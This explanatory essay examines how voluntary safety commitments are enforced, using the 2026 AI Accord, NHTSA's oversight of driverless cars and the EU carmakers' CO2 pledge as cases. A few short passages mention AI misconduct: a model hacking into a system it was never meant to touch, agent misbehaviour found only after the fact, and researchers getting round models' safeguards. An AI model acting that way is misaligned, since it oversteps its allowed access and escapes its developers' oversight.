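# How voluntary safety commitments by technology companies are enforced

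## What it means to enforce a voluntary commitment

Companies that build new and hazardous technologies often promise safety measures that no law requires. Carmakers, chemical producers and nuclear plant operators have all done so. The developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are the latest to do it. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord") with President Trump. It covers internal safety controls and outside audits. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. As the National Law Review points out, it carries no penalties, names no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets up no government certification.

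Other industries have long faced the question of how to hold companies to voluntary commitments. A voluntary commitment is a public promise of conduct that no law required the company to make. Enforcement is any process that detects a possible breach of the promise, confirms it, and leaves the company worse off for it. A court or regulator can do this, as can an insurer, a large customer or a trade association. The definition is deliberately broad. Limiting enforcement to the state would make "enforcing a voluntary commitment" close to a contradiction and exclude every case in which private pressure made a company keep its word.

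"Voluntary" can refer to three freedoms that people often confuse. A company may be free to join, in that no law requires it to sign. It may be free to ignore the commitment, in that it faces no legal sanction if it signs and then does nothing. And it may be free to leave whenever it likes. Only the first freedom is needed for a commitment to be voluntary. Under US car law, for example, a manufacturer whose design does not meet a federal safety standard can ask for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It does not have to ask, but the regulator can attach terms to the exemption, and a manufacturer that accepts the exemption must comply with them.

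The freedom to leave probably deserves more attention than it gets. A company will most want to drop a promise when keeping it has become expensive, which may well be when the promise matters most. A notice period, or a rule that a company can withdraw only in public, at least gives everyone else some warning. As far as the Accord's own legal force goes, its signatories have all three freedoms. (A signatory that claimed to be performing when it was not would be in a different position, since deception law might reach the false claim.)

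### Four steps, and two promises to try them on

Enforcing a voluntary commitment requires four things. The commitment has to be precise enough that some particular act or omission would break it; otherwise, even the threat of a large fine has little effect. Someone has to be able to detect a breach. Someone credible has to find that the breach happened, not just allege it. And that finding has to lead to a consequence the company would make an effort to avoid.

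The promise "95% of cars will have automatic brakes by a set date" resembles a pledge that carmakers made about automatic emergency braking, a system that applies the brakes by itself when a forward crash is imminent. The promise is fairly precise because it includes a number, a feature and a deadline, but it doesn't specify how well the brakes must work or whether the 95% applies to each company or to the industry as a whole. Suppose one maker with a tenth of the market fits the system to 60% of its cars while everyone else reaches 99%. The industry total is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 99 = 95.1%, so if the figure applies to the whole industry, the promise has been kept despite that maker's low rate. If it applies to each company separately, the same maker is 35 percentage points short.

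Once someone has decided which cars count toward the total, it is easy to check the cars and find a breach. Anyone can read the equipment list, a sceptic can buy a car and test it, and the rest is mostly counting. Imposing a consequence is harder because the promise sets none for a company that stops at 80%, so any consequence has to come from elsewhere.

The commitment "we will have robust controls", which is close to the Accord's "robust internal processes and controls", sets no threshold for what counts as robust. Even a bad incident does not settle whether a company broke it. If a model hacks into a system it was never supposed to touch, the developer can reply that robust controls make such events rarer but do not eliminate them, and sometimes that reply will be correct.

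Connor Martin, who used to help run the US government committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, makes a related complaint in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put the controls in place, and Martin calls both words unfalsifiable. He finds "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards. His reading is a little harsh, because the signatories end by writing that each of the companies "are committed to doing this", which an ordinary reader would take as a promise. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces that sentence. But even if "shall" replaced "should" throughout, "robust" would still be undefined.

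Some parts of the Accord are firmer, because an outsider could establish whether a company has a board committee that receives the safety audits and whether it has hired an outside auditor (an independent person or firm that checks whether the company's controls work). It is much harder to establish whether the committee or the auditor is any good. According to the National Law Review, the text does not specify auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, or whether anyone outside the company sees the results, so detection depends heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. The journalist David Sanger (2026) observes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the companies discovered virtually all recent cases of AI agent misbehavior after the fact. The promise of "robust controls" is therefore hard to enforce at all four steps, while the braking promise is hard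 to enforce at one.

Vague commitments do have some advantages. Detailed technical rules go out of date quickly in a field like this one, while a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay relevant for longer. Precise targets are also easier to game. The US car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, raised this concern in its 2016 *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. If a driverless car always met the same dummy pedestrians in the same order on the same track, its maker could program it to stop in those places without its sensors having detected anything. Vehicle emissions tests had already been gamed in a similar way. One solution is to specify the procedure precisely and leave the engineering open. If a company promises that "an auditor will test our controls every six months and publish the results", outsiders can see whether it has broken the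 promise, and the company can still change its technology.

The four steps don't include checking whether a commitment is effective, which Martin's old committee has to consider. By law, its agreements with companies must be effective as well as verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A company could keep a promise to publish a safety report every March without the reports making anyone safer.

### Assessment, certification, approval, recall

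Four arrangements with rather similar names come up constantly in arguments about car safety, and increasingly about AI.

A safety self-assessment is a company's own published account of how it handles the risks of its product. NHTSA has invited developers of driverless cars to write these assessments since 2017 but does not require them to. Self-certification, by contrast, is required by law. The maker itself must declare that its product meets binding standards, though it does not need government approval first.

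Pre-market approval means that a product may not be sold or used until an authority has licensed or approved it, as with drugs and airliners in the US. Recall power applies after a product is sold, and is the legal authority to make a manufacturer notify owners of a defect and remedy it.

Under an approval system, the maker has to wait until it has satisfied the authority, whereas under a recall system the product is already on the road while the authority builds its case. In 2016 NHTSA considered whether driverless cars should need approval, but took no position. Approval might win public trust and so speed up the technology. But the agency would have needed far more staff and money, and with few objective measures for the new functions, it would have had to rely on engineering judgment. Aviation officials added that they deal with a few manufacturers and only rarely with an entirely new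 airliner, whereas carmakers bring out models every year. Frontier AI has few developers, like aviation, but they release models often, and the measures of safety are still disputed.

### What the US car regulator can and cannot do

NHTSA is part of the US Department of Transportation and gets its powers from a 1966 act of Congress. It issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are binding minimum requirements for equipment such as seat belts, airbags, mirrors and brake hoses. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA said in a letter interpreting the law that it "does not approve or certify vehicles or items of equipment".

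The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks cars after they go on sale. It buys new cars from dealerships through competitive bidding, so that it tests what customers get rather than a prototype the maker has prepared for testing. It cannot test every model against every standard every year, so it chooses by risk, based on complaints, past failures, sales volume and whether the design is new. NHTSA wrote in 2016 that serious non-compliance was rare, although it was describing its own system.

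Most standards assume a human driver, so there may be little to certify a driverless car's software against. Voluntary commitments tend to develop where standards are missing. The recall power also covers defects that no standard addresses. The U.S. Code (2023) defines a defect to include any defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material", so a car can meet every standard and still be defective. Under the same chapter, a maker that complied with a standard can still be liable at common law.

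To order a recall, the Secretary of Transportation, for whom NHTSA acts, first makes an initial decision that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a standard, sends the maker the information behind the decision, and publishes a notice. The maker then has a right to argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety, and any other interested person may also speak. If the final decision goes against the maker, the Secretary has no discretion under the U.S. Code and "shall order" the maker to notify owners, purchasers and dealers and to remedy the fault. The maker can fight the order in court, but in the meantime the U.S. Code allows the Secretary to order a provisional notice telling owners about the dispute. A maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it bears on safety must report it without waiting for an order.

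Measured against the four steps, this system is nearly complete. It has a rule to break, an agency that can look for breaches, a procedure for finding them, and a financial penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) says that NHTSA can request information from manufacturers, obtain equipment to test, open investigations and, under a 2021 order, collect reports of crashes involving automated driving. The system is also slow, and investigations generally take 4 to 18 months. In 2016, NHTSA said it would need a new statute before it could issue cease-and-desist orders against imminent hazards.

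NHTSA, in short, has no power to license a car before sale, and it does have the power to require a recall afterwards.

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it, and the approval is valid throughout the Union. Since 2020, EU law has also given national authorities and the European Commission stronger powers to check cars already on the market and to require corrections, including recalls.

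| Who can... | US cars | European cars (type approval) | US frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve before sale? | Nobody; makers self-certify | A national approval authority | Nobody |
| demand data? | NHTSA | National authorities and the Commission | The Federal Trade Commission, when it investigates a company; some states, under their own laws |
| stop sales? | A court, at the government's request; NHTSA has no emergency order of its own | National authorities and the Commission | Unsettled; the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 |
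| order a remedy? | NHTSA, by recall | National authorities and the Commission | No agency has a recall power |

A June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices in general and has no specific mandate for AI safety. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article hostile to the Accord, reports that the commission is investigating the disclosure and containment practices of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and that it plans compulsory demands for information.

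The entry on stopping sales is unusual. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both down for everybody, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, but Anthropic said the department's letter contained no details of the security concern. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government had no standard process for testing such a claim and no proportionate remedy. It is also unclear whether export law covers a foreigner typing a question into a model that runs on American servers, and an Anthropic customer sued over this within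 two weeks. The Accord attaches no consequence to its promise, while the June letter imposed a very heavy one without a published standard or a procedure through which Anthropic could have contested the finding.

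## Why a company keeps a costly promise that no court will enforce

A company deciding whether to keep an expensive promise has to consider how much it would lose by breaking it, and also how likely it is that anyone would find out. If it cares only about money, it will comply when

*cost of complying ≤ probability of detection × total loss on detection.*

"Detection" here means that someone finds the breach and proves it well enough for a consequence to follow. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million, and a company that skips it has a 30% chance of detection. Complying is cheaper only if detection would cost the company more than about $167 million (50 ÷ 0.3). A $1 million fine adds only $300,000 to the expected cost of skipping the measure, which is too little by itself to make complying cheaper. The other $166 million would have to come from other consequences, such as lost customers,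 lawsuits or a stricter law.

Better detection can make up for a weak penalty. If an auditor raised the chance of detection to 90%, a loss of about $56 million would be enough.

A company that keeps a vague promise may also be blamed for breaking it. Suppose outsiders would wrongly conclude 20% of the time that a compliant company had cheated. Complying then lowers the risk of the loss only from 30% to 20%, so the loss needed to justify spending $50 million rises to $500 million (50 ÷ 0.1). The Accord's promise of "robust controls" has this problem.

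### The threat of a law

The biggest loss a company fears is often a new law. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a polluter negotiating with a regulator. If the talks fail, the regulator can turn to the legislature, which imposes a mandatory standard with some fixed probability. In the simplest version, the polluter accepts a voluntary standard if it costs no more than the cost of the mandatory standard multiplied by the probability that the legislature imposes it.

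If a mandate would cost a firm $200 million and has a 25% chance of being enacted, the firm will accept a voluntary standard costing up to $50 million. If an election cuts that chance to 5%, the most it will accept is $10 million, even though the hazard hasn't changed.

In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), the same two economists found that with a single firm there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. The more likely a mandate is, the more the firm generally does. If a mandate is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, though it may not. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* provides some evidence that firms respond to such threats. It reports that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, but it measured that threat by membership in conservation groups, whose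 members might also have put pressure on firms directly.

Signing an agreement and keeping it are separate decisions. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) assumes that an agreement has no legal force, so the regulator can punish a breach only by seeking legislation afterwards. That punishment would come some years later, and companies discount future costs. With the same $200 million mandate and 25% chance, the threat has an expected cost to the firm of $50 million if talks fail today. If a breach would bring the same threat only after five years, and the firm discounts at 10% a year, that cost falls to about $31 million. A promise that costs $40 million is then worth signing but not worth keeping. Glachant points out that a firm may sign with no intention of complying, only to postpone the law.

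In Glachant's model, governments make such agreements because of lobbying. Without it, the legislature would pass the ideal law. Lobbying weakens the law, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison but also makes the threat of legislation weaker. If the legislature resists lobbying fairly well, agreements do better than laws when firms are patient, because patient firms take the future punishment seriously. If lobbying is strong, agreements do better when firms are impatient, because the law would be poor and the threat of it barely affects those firms anyway.

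### Reputation and free riders

Concern for its reputation can sometimes lead a company to keep a promise that the law does not enforce. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, modelled a monopolist whose customers cannot see how clean its products are. The monopolist has a reason to let quality slip if it sells to them only once, but it may keep quality high to build a good reputation if it expects to sell to them again.

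The value of a company's good name depends on how long the company expects to use it. Suppose the name brings in an extra $10 million a year, and future income is discounted at 10% a year. The name would be worth $100 million to a company that expects to trade indefinitely, and about $32 million to one that expects to leave the market in four years. A one-off saving of $50 million from breaking a promise would tempt only the company that is leaving.

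When firms in an industry make a joint promise, they share a reputation and the threat of a law. This creates a free-rider problem, in which each firm would like the others to pay for preventing the law. Imagine ten firms that would each lose $200 million under a new law. Each can save $10 million by quietly breaking the promise, and each breach makes the law 3 percentage points more likely. A firm that cheats adds only $6 million to its own expected costs, for a net gain of $4 million. But if all ten cheat, the law becomes 30 points more likely, and each firm saves $10 million at an expected cost of $60 million.

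Segerson and Miceli found that free riding can make an agreement less likely, but Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that when an industry must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax, a sub-group of firms still has a reason to take part. That may be enough for pollution, since the firms that join can cut more to make up for the rest. It helps less with safety, because extra care at one company usually can't make up for an accident at another. This is partly why the nuclear and chemical industries set up bodies to police their own members.

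### The enforcement pyramid

Real managers are not always as calculating as the ones in these models. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, went out with nursing home inspectors and often saw managers pay for costly improvements when the legal risk of refusing was close to zero. Asked why, some answered that it was the law, and others that they agreed with the inspector about what was best for the residents. Braithwaite also met plenty of managers who would exploit any leniency. (A voluntary promise can't draw on respect for the law, although some managers will feel bound because they gave their word.)

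In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) ask how a regulator should deal with a mix of conscientious managers and managers who will cheat if they can. Punishing everyone antagonises the first group, while relying on persuasion lets the second group cheat. They recommend tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory in which the regulator cooperates at first, punishes a firm that cheats, and forgives it once it complies again. This works best when the two sides meet repeatedly, because a profit-maximising firm that will never see the regulator again has no reason to respond to persuasion.

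The regulator needs a range of sanctions to punish in proportion, and Ayres and Braithwaite draw this range as a pyramid. In their example, most regulation takes place at the bottom, through persuasion. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes. Above that, it can suspend the firm's licence and, at the top, revoke it.

The moderate sanctions in the middle of the enforcement pyramid matter because drastic powers are hard to use. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, it will almost never do so, and the station knows this. The US government likewise had few options between doing nothing and sending the export-control letter that it sent Anthropic in June 2026.

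Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a pyramid for whole industries. The lowest level is self-regulation. The next is "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. Above that are ordinary regulations with discretionary punishment, then regulations with automatic punishment. Fear of moving up a level can give a trade association a reason to discipline its members, which helps limit free riding.

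This kind of enforcement depends on a credible threat of severe sanctions. A voluntary accord is the base of a pyramid of increasingly severe sanctions, but the upper levels may not exist, and a company can make its own guess about whether a legislature will ever create them. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that self-regulation and persuasion are less likely to work without the top level. Even the power to shut a company down is not a credible threat if the government is known to depend on that company.

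Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the sanctions at the top of an enforcement pyramid are working. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies identified a group of "benign big guns", which had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or revoking broadcasting licences, but hardly ever used them. The threat may have been so effective that the agencies didn't need to act, or they may have been unwilling to. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show how well these agencies achieved their goals.

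### The European carmakers' promise on CO2

A promise European carmakers made in 1998 is a good test of these ideas because it set a numerical target and a deadline and produced years of data. New cars sold in the European Union in 1995 emitted an average of 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre. In 1996 the member states' environment ministers called for 120 g/km by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, asked the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) to offer a voluntary commitment.

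In *Beyond Voluntary*, Milor (2025) reconstructed the negotiations from the archives of ACEA and of PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën cars. ACEA's first offer, in 1997, was 155 g/km by 2005, a cut of 9.5%. ACEA based this figure on an outgoing test that gave lower readings, and it was equivalent to 169 g/km on the new test. The Commission dismissed the offer as "business as usual" and warned that EU legislation would set the industry's targets if the talks failed.

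In February 1998, at a workshop in Strasbourg, the Commission showed the carmakers its first ideas for a directive, a binding EU law. These included financial penalties and trade bans. The companies also feared what the European Parliament might add, since it had discussed 90 g/km. According to Milor, ACEA offered 140 g/km less than three weeks later, a cut of 25%, but with a later deadline of 2008.

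This is close to what Segerson and Miceli's model predicts, since the companies offered much more once a law looked likely. The evidence comes from the industry's side because the public archives are still closed, and carmakers like to present themselves as victims of regulators. But much of it is private letters and minutes, in which they had less reason to pretend.

The threat put much less pressure on individual companies once they had signed. The final text, annexed to the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998), set a target only for the average of all ACEA members' sales. ACEA and the Commission would monitor progress together, and official reports would not give results for individual companies. German makers of large cars had wanted collective monitoring because they feared becoming "black sheep". Milor found that the companies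 had not secretly divided up the 140 g/km target among themselves, although many outsiders suspected they had. Porsche, whose cars emitted the most, therefore had no target of its own to break.

The text also gave ACEA several possible excuses, including its assumptions that suitable fuels would be available and that foreign competitors would make similar efforts. It included an interim range of 165–170 g/km for 2003, which ACEA stressed was not a commitment "of any sort". The Commission replied that it would consider binding legislation if the carmakers missed that range or the final target.

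Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009, after the Commission told them that the alternative was a directive. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the yearly averages for new cars, with a small correction for changes in the test:

| Year | European makers (g/km) | Japanese makers (g/km) | Korean makers (g/km) |
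|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

The European makers finished 2008 at 152.3 g/km, 12.3 grams over their target, after making roughly three-quarters of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean makers came within 3 grams of theirs, but they had an extra year, and the financial crisis was pushing buyers towards smaller cars.

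The interim range was too easy. European carmakers beat it in 2003, averaging 162.5 g/km, so the Commission had no formal reason to turn to legislation. But they now had to cut 4.5 grams a year to meet the 2008 target. They had managed only about 2.2 grams a year since 2000, and the average fell by just one gram between 2004 and 2006.

Carmakers could say in their defence that the cars people bought had become much bigger and more powerful, and governments had done little to steer buyers with taxes. But according to the European Commission, ACEA had assumed in 1998 that it could reach the target without new tax measures.

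The official monitoring was also slow. The campaign group Transport & Environment complained of regular delays in *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*. The European Commission published the figures for 2005, 2006 and 2007 in a single report, *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from cars in the EU* (2009), after the 2008 deadline.

The European Commission acted before that deadline. In February 2007 its *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) stated that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and announced legislation. The European makers' average then fell by 7.4 grams between 2006 and 2008, much faster than before. It is unclear how much of this fall the renewed threat caused, because new models take years to develop and the Commission thought the financial crisis and government scrappage schemes might explain part of the fall in 2008 and 2009.

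The EU adopted the binding regulation in April 2009. It set an average of 130 g/km for new cars, allowed heavier cars to emit more than lighter ones, and added a target of 95 g/km for 2020. The 130 g/km limit covered 65% of the new fleet in 2012 and all of it only from 2015. Carmakers that had missed the voluntary target of 140 g/km in 2008 had seven more years before the binding limit applied in full. In Glachant's model, this kind of delay makes it attractive to sign a commitment and then miss it.

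It is hard to know whether a law would have come sooner without the agreement. Member states had rejected the Commission's proposals for CO2-based car taxes in 1992 and 1995, and the Commission's environment department admitted it was having trouble drafting a directive. A proposal in 1998 might therefore also have failed.

### How much of this applies to safety

The carmakers' promise to cut CO2 is in some ways an easier case than a safety promise. An official test measures each model's emissions, and three-quarters of the promised cut brings roughly three-quarters of the benefit. Safety promises often concern rare events that no routine test will reveal, and a company that does three-quarters of its promised security work may have left out the part that would have stopped an attack. But a serious accident produces victims who can sue and attracts far more attention than 12 extra grams of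 CO2, so a company may lose more if it is caught breaking a safety promise.

The difference between signing and complying probably applies to technology companies too. A threat can lead a whole industry to make a promise while giving each company little reason to keep it. Company-by-company reporting would help, as would interim targets strict enough to show early that an industry is falling behind.

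Governments may also be quicker to replace a weak promise when lives are at stake. ACEA made a voluntary agreement on pedestrian safety in 2001, and the EU turned it into a directive in 2003. Milor quotes an official in the Commission's industry department who told PSA in 1996 that CO2 took "second place" to safety and to other exhaust pollutants.

There is still a good case for voluntary arrangements, especially when nobody yet knows how to write a sensible standard, because companies can start work before a regulator has settled on definitions and tests. In 2004, five years before the regulation existed, the average new car sold in the EU emitted 12.4% less CO2 than in 1995, although some of that improvement would presumably have happened anyway. The agreement took about two years to negotiate, roughly as long as the regulation took to pass.

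Voluntary arrangements are also flexible. PSA's representative in Brussels argued that it was difficult to fix values in advance while the technology was still changing, and a target for the average car let companies look for the cheapest way to meet it. One way was to sell more diesel cars, which emitted less CO2 than petrol cars but more nitrogen oxides. DieselNet's *EU* page on the agreements describes them as an important factor in Europe's shift to diesel.

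A regulator can also use a voluntary period to learn what a future law should require. The EU gained years of experience measuring average emissions, but it learned much less about individual firms because the agreement kept company results out of official reports. In 2010 the European Commission wrote that its monitoring data were not good enough to assess in detail how far each manufacturer was from the new law's interim targets.

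## Published self-assessments for driverless cars

Under the US scheme for driverless cars, each company publishes its own report but does not have to show in it that the car meets any particular standard. The European carmakers' CO2 agreement, by contrast, set a numerical target, but official reports gave no results for individual companies.

The scheme dates from September 2017, when the Department of Transportation replaced its 2016 policy with new guidance, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The guidance covers vehicles that can do all of the driving at least some of the time, known as levels 3 to 5 of automation. These range from cars that may hand control back to a person (level 3) to cars that never need one (level 5). The scheme does not cover level 2 systems, which steer and brake but need the driver to keep watching the road.

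### What NHTSA asked companies to write

NHTSA encouraged developers to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment covering 12 subjects. Five are about the driving itself: the engineering process, the conditions the car is designed for, how it detects and responds to other road users, what it does when something fails, and how the company tests all of this. The other seven are communication between the car and people, cybersecurity, protection in a crash, behaviour after a crash, data recording, training for staff and customers, and compliance with traffic laws.

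The guidance contains goals for each subject but no thresholds. For example, a car that can no longer drive safely should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", perhaps by stopping outside the flow of traffic, but NHTSA did not specify how often a car had to succeed in doing so.

Companies could also choose their own format, and the template NHTSA wrote for one of the 12 subjects was optional. NHTSA wanted concise reports that left out trade secrets and did not list every step a company had taken. For each subject, it encouraged the company to say either that it had considered the subject during development or that the subject did not apply.

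Having "considered" a safety measure is a very easy standard to meet. For example, the guidance encourages companies to consider whether to monitor the alertness of a person who may have to take over the driving. A company could decide against monitoring and still truthfully report that it had considered it.

Nobody had to file a report, and a company that did file one did not have to wait for approval or delay its tests. NHTSA wrote that the guidance had "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". (Its recall power did apply to driverless cars, whether or not their makers had published anything.)

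NHTSA had decent reasons for such a loose arrangement in 2017. No single standard existed for judging these systems, and the agency wanted companies to try different approaches to safety. It hoped the reports would build public trust and help the industry develop its own norms.

But NHTSA also discouraged states from requiring a self-assessment before allowing tests. It named the states as an important audience for the reports, yet wrote that it "strongly encourages States not to codify" the guidance as a legal requirement for testing or deployment. It was concerned that conflicting state and federal rules could hold the technology back.

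### Who filed a report

In 2020, 23 of the 66 companies with permits to test in California had filed a self-assessment, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. Ensar Becic, a project manager at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, told a conference that some of these reports were "quite detailed and technical" and others were "marketing brochures".

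The number has grown slowly since. In August 2026 the federal index of these reports, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, listed 26 companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Ford and Nvidia. It also named nine others whose links NHTSA had removed because they no longer worked, for a total of 35. The Congressional Research Service had counted 33 in March 2026, with 24 reports still public. The two counts are consistent if two more companies filed between March and August and no more links stopped working.

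The share of the industry that has filed is hard to estimate because a voluntary scheme has no official list of companies that ought to file. California permits are only a rough substitute, since companies can test in other states. A report that needs no approval and can be short should take little work to write, so if only about a third of California's permit holders had filed one by 2020, the rest probably expected to gain very little from it.

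Tesla and Avride are missing from the index. The scheme excludes level 2 systems such as Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in Tesla customers' cars, but that does not explain the absence of Tesla's driverless Cybercab taxis in Austin, Texas. NHTSA is investigating those taxis, according to *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026).

In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating crashes involving Avride, which also operates in Texas. In these crashes, Avride's system had trouble changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering its lane, or dealing with stationary objects that partly blocked the way. NHTSA did not need a self-assessment to find the problem. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the investigation followed a review of video footage and of incident reports, which Avride had to file under NHTSA's compulsory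 crash-reporting order.

The presence or absence of a report does not prove how careful a company is. NHTSA warns that being listed on the index is not an endorsement. Uber is one of the nine companies with a dead link.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, six months after NHTSA published the guidance, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running a driving system that Uber was still developing, with a human operator to supervise it. The Volvo's own emergency braking had been switched off. FreightWaves reports that after the crash Uber kept that braking active and put a second operator in each car.

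The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. When NTSB (2019) sent out its recommendations that December, it identified two safety issues: Uber's "inadequate safety culture", and the need for risk-management requirements for anyone testing automated vehicles on public roads. Two of the recommendations were for NHTSA:

- H-19-47 asked it to require a self-assessment from every company that was testing, or intended to test, a developmental driving system on public roads.
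- H-19-48 asked it to evaluate those reports continuously and determine whether each company's plans had appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of the human operator where there was one.

The NTSB also asked Arizona to require an application from each developer, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. It asked Uber to finish introducing a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

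These recommendations would have turned the self-assessments from a publicity exercise into an enforceable requirement. A company that failed to file would have been in breach, and NHTSA's evaluation would have provided a credible judgment of whether a company's safeguards were adequate. States could then have used that judgment to decide whether to allow the tests, as Becic explained. NHTSA would not have needed the power to license cars.

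Uber introduced a safety management system, and in 2024 the NTSB closed its recommendation that the company do so. No law had required this. Uber changed only after its car had killed a person, and after a public investigation and a temporary halt to its testing. Pressure on a company's reputation can therefore work, even if it comes too late to prevent the first death.

### Was there no way to judge the reports?

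NHTSA rejected both recommendations on 6 March 2020. NHTSA (2020) wrote that it was not aware of any consensus among developers on how to evaluate the reports "from a safety perspective". It called the voluntary approach the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to revisit the issue when there was more agreement.

It was hard to show statistically that driverless cars were safer than human drivers. If human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous driverless fleet would have about a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without one (*e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A company would therefore need roughly 300 million miles without a fatal crash before it could say with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower rate of fatal crashes. If it made a major change to the software during that time, it would arguably have to restart the count.

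Less serious crashes are more frequent, so they provide evidence sooner. The Congressional Research Service cites an industry review in which highly automated cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 7 million miles. But the cars drove only in selected areas, which makes the comparison difficult. By March 2026, researchers and developers still had not agreed on how best to assess the technology. Even Becic, who wanted NHTSA to evaluate the reports, said that the Tempe investigators kept asking how to judge a company's safety plans without any standards.

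This is a good reason not to give each car a safety score, but a weaker reason not to look at the plans at all. Inspectors can find out whether a company monitors its operators, how many of them sit in each car, and whether it has switched off the emergency braking without knowing how well the software drives. A small team could have checked for such safeguards in 2020, and H-19-48 specifically mentioned monitoring operators.

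The lack of consensus also has little to do with H-19-47, since NHTSA could have required companies to file reports without grading them. NHTSA did not argue that compulsory reports would just mean more marketing brochures, or that the public might assume the government had checked them, though that would have been a fair objection to adopting H-19-47 alone.

The letter referred to consensus "among the developers", so NHTSA was waiting for agreement from the companies that would have to pass the evaluation. Some of them may have wanted clear criteria, if only to reassure the public, but a company that expected to do badly had no reason to agree quickly.

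On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a global technical regulation for automated driving, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe voting in favour. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the draft covered the manufacturer's safety management system, its testing and its monitoring of cars after deployment. The draft also required a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

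The vote suggests that regulators can agree on what a company has to demonstrate without first agreeing on a single measure of safety, though someone will still have to judge whether a safety case is convincing. The vote came six years after NHTSA's letter, so the same agreement may not have been possible in 2020. The regulation has no legal force in the US unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking, which Covington expects to be lengthy and uncertain.

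The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes the voluntary reports as having "a very limited benefit", because NHTSA does not evaluate them and many contain no meaningful safety or technical information. The page gives closing dates for several other recommendations, including the one to Uber, but none for H-19-47 or H-19-48.

### AV STEP, a voluntary programme with an evaluator

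NHTSA came closer to the NTSB's position in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), or AV STEP, proposed a voluntary national programme to evaluate and oversee driverless vehicles. Companies that joined would have to report to NHTSA, disclose information to the public and deal with an independent assessor.

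In return, companies might receive exemptions from federal standards written for cars with human drivers, and NHTSA would get information that could help it write standards for driverless cars. This arrangement was much more serious than the self-assessments because companies that chose to join would have to meet its obligations.

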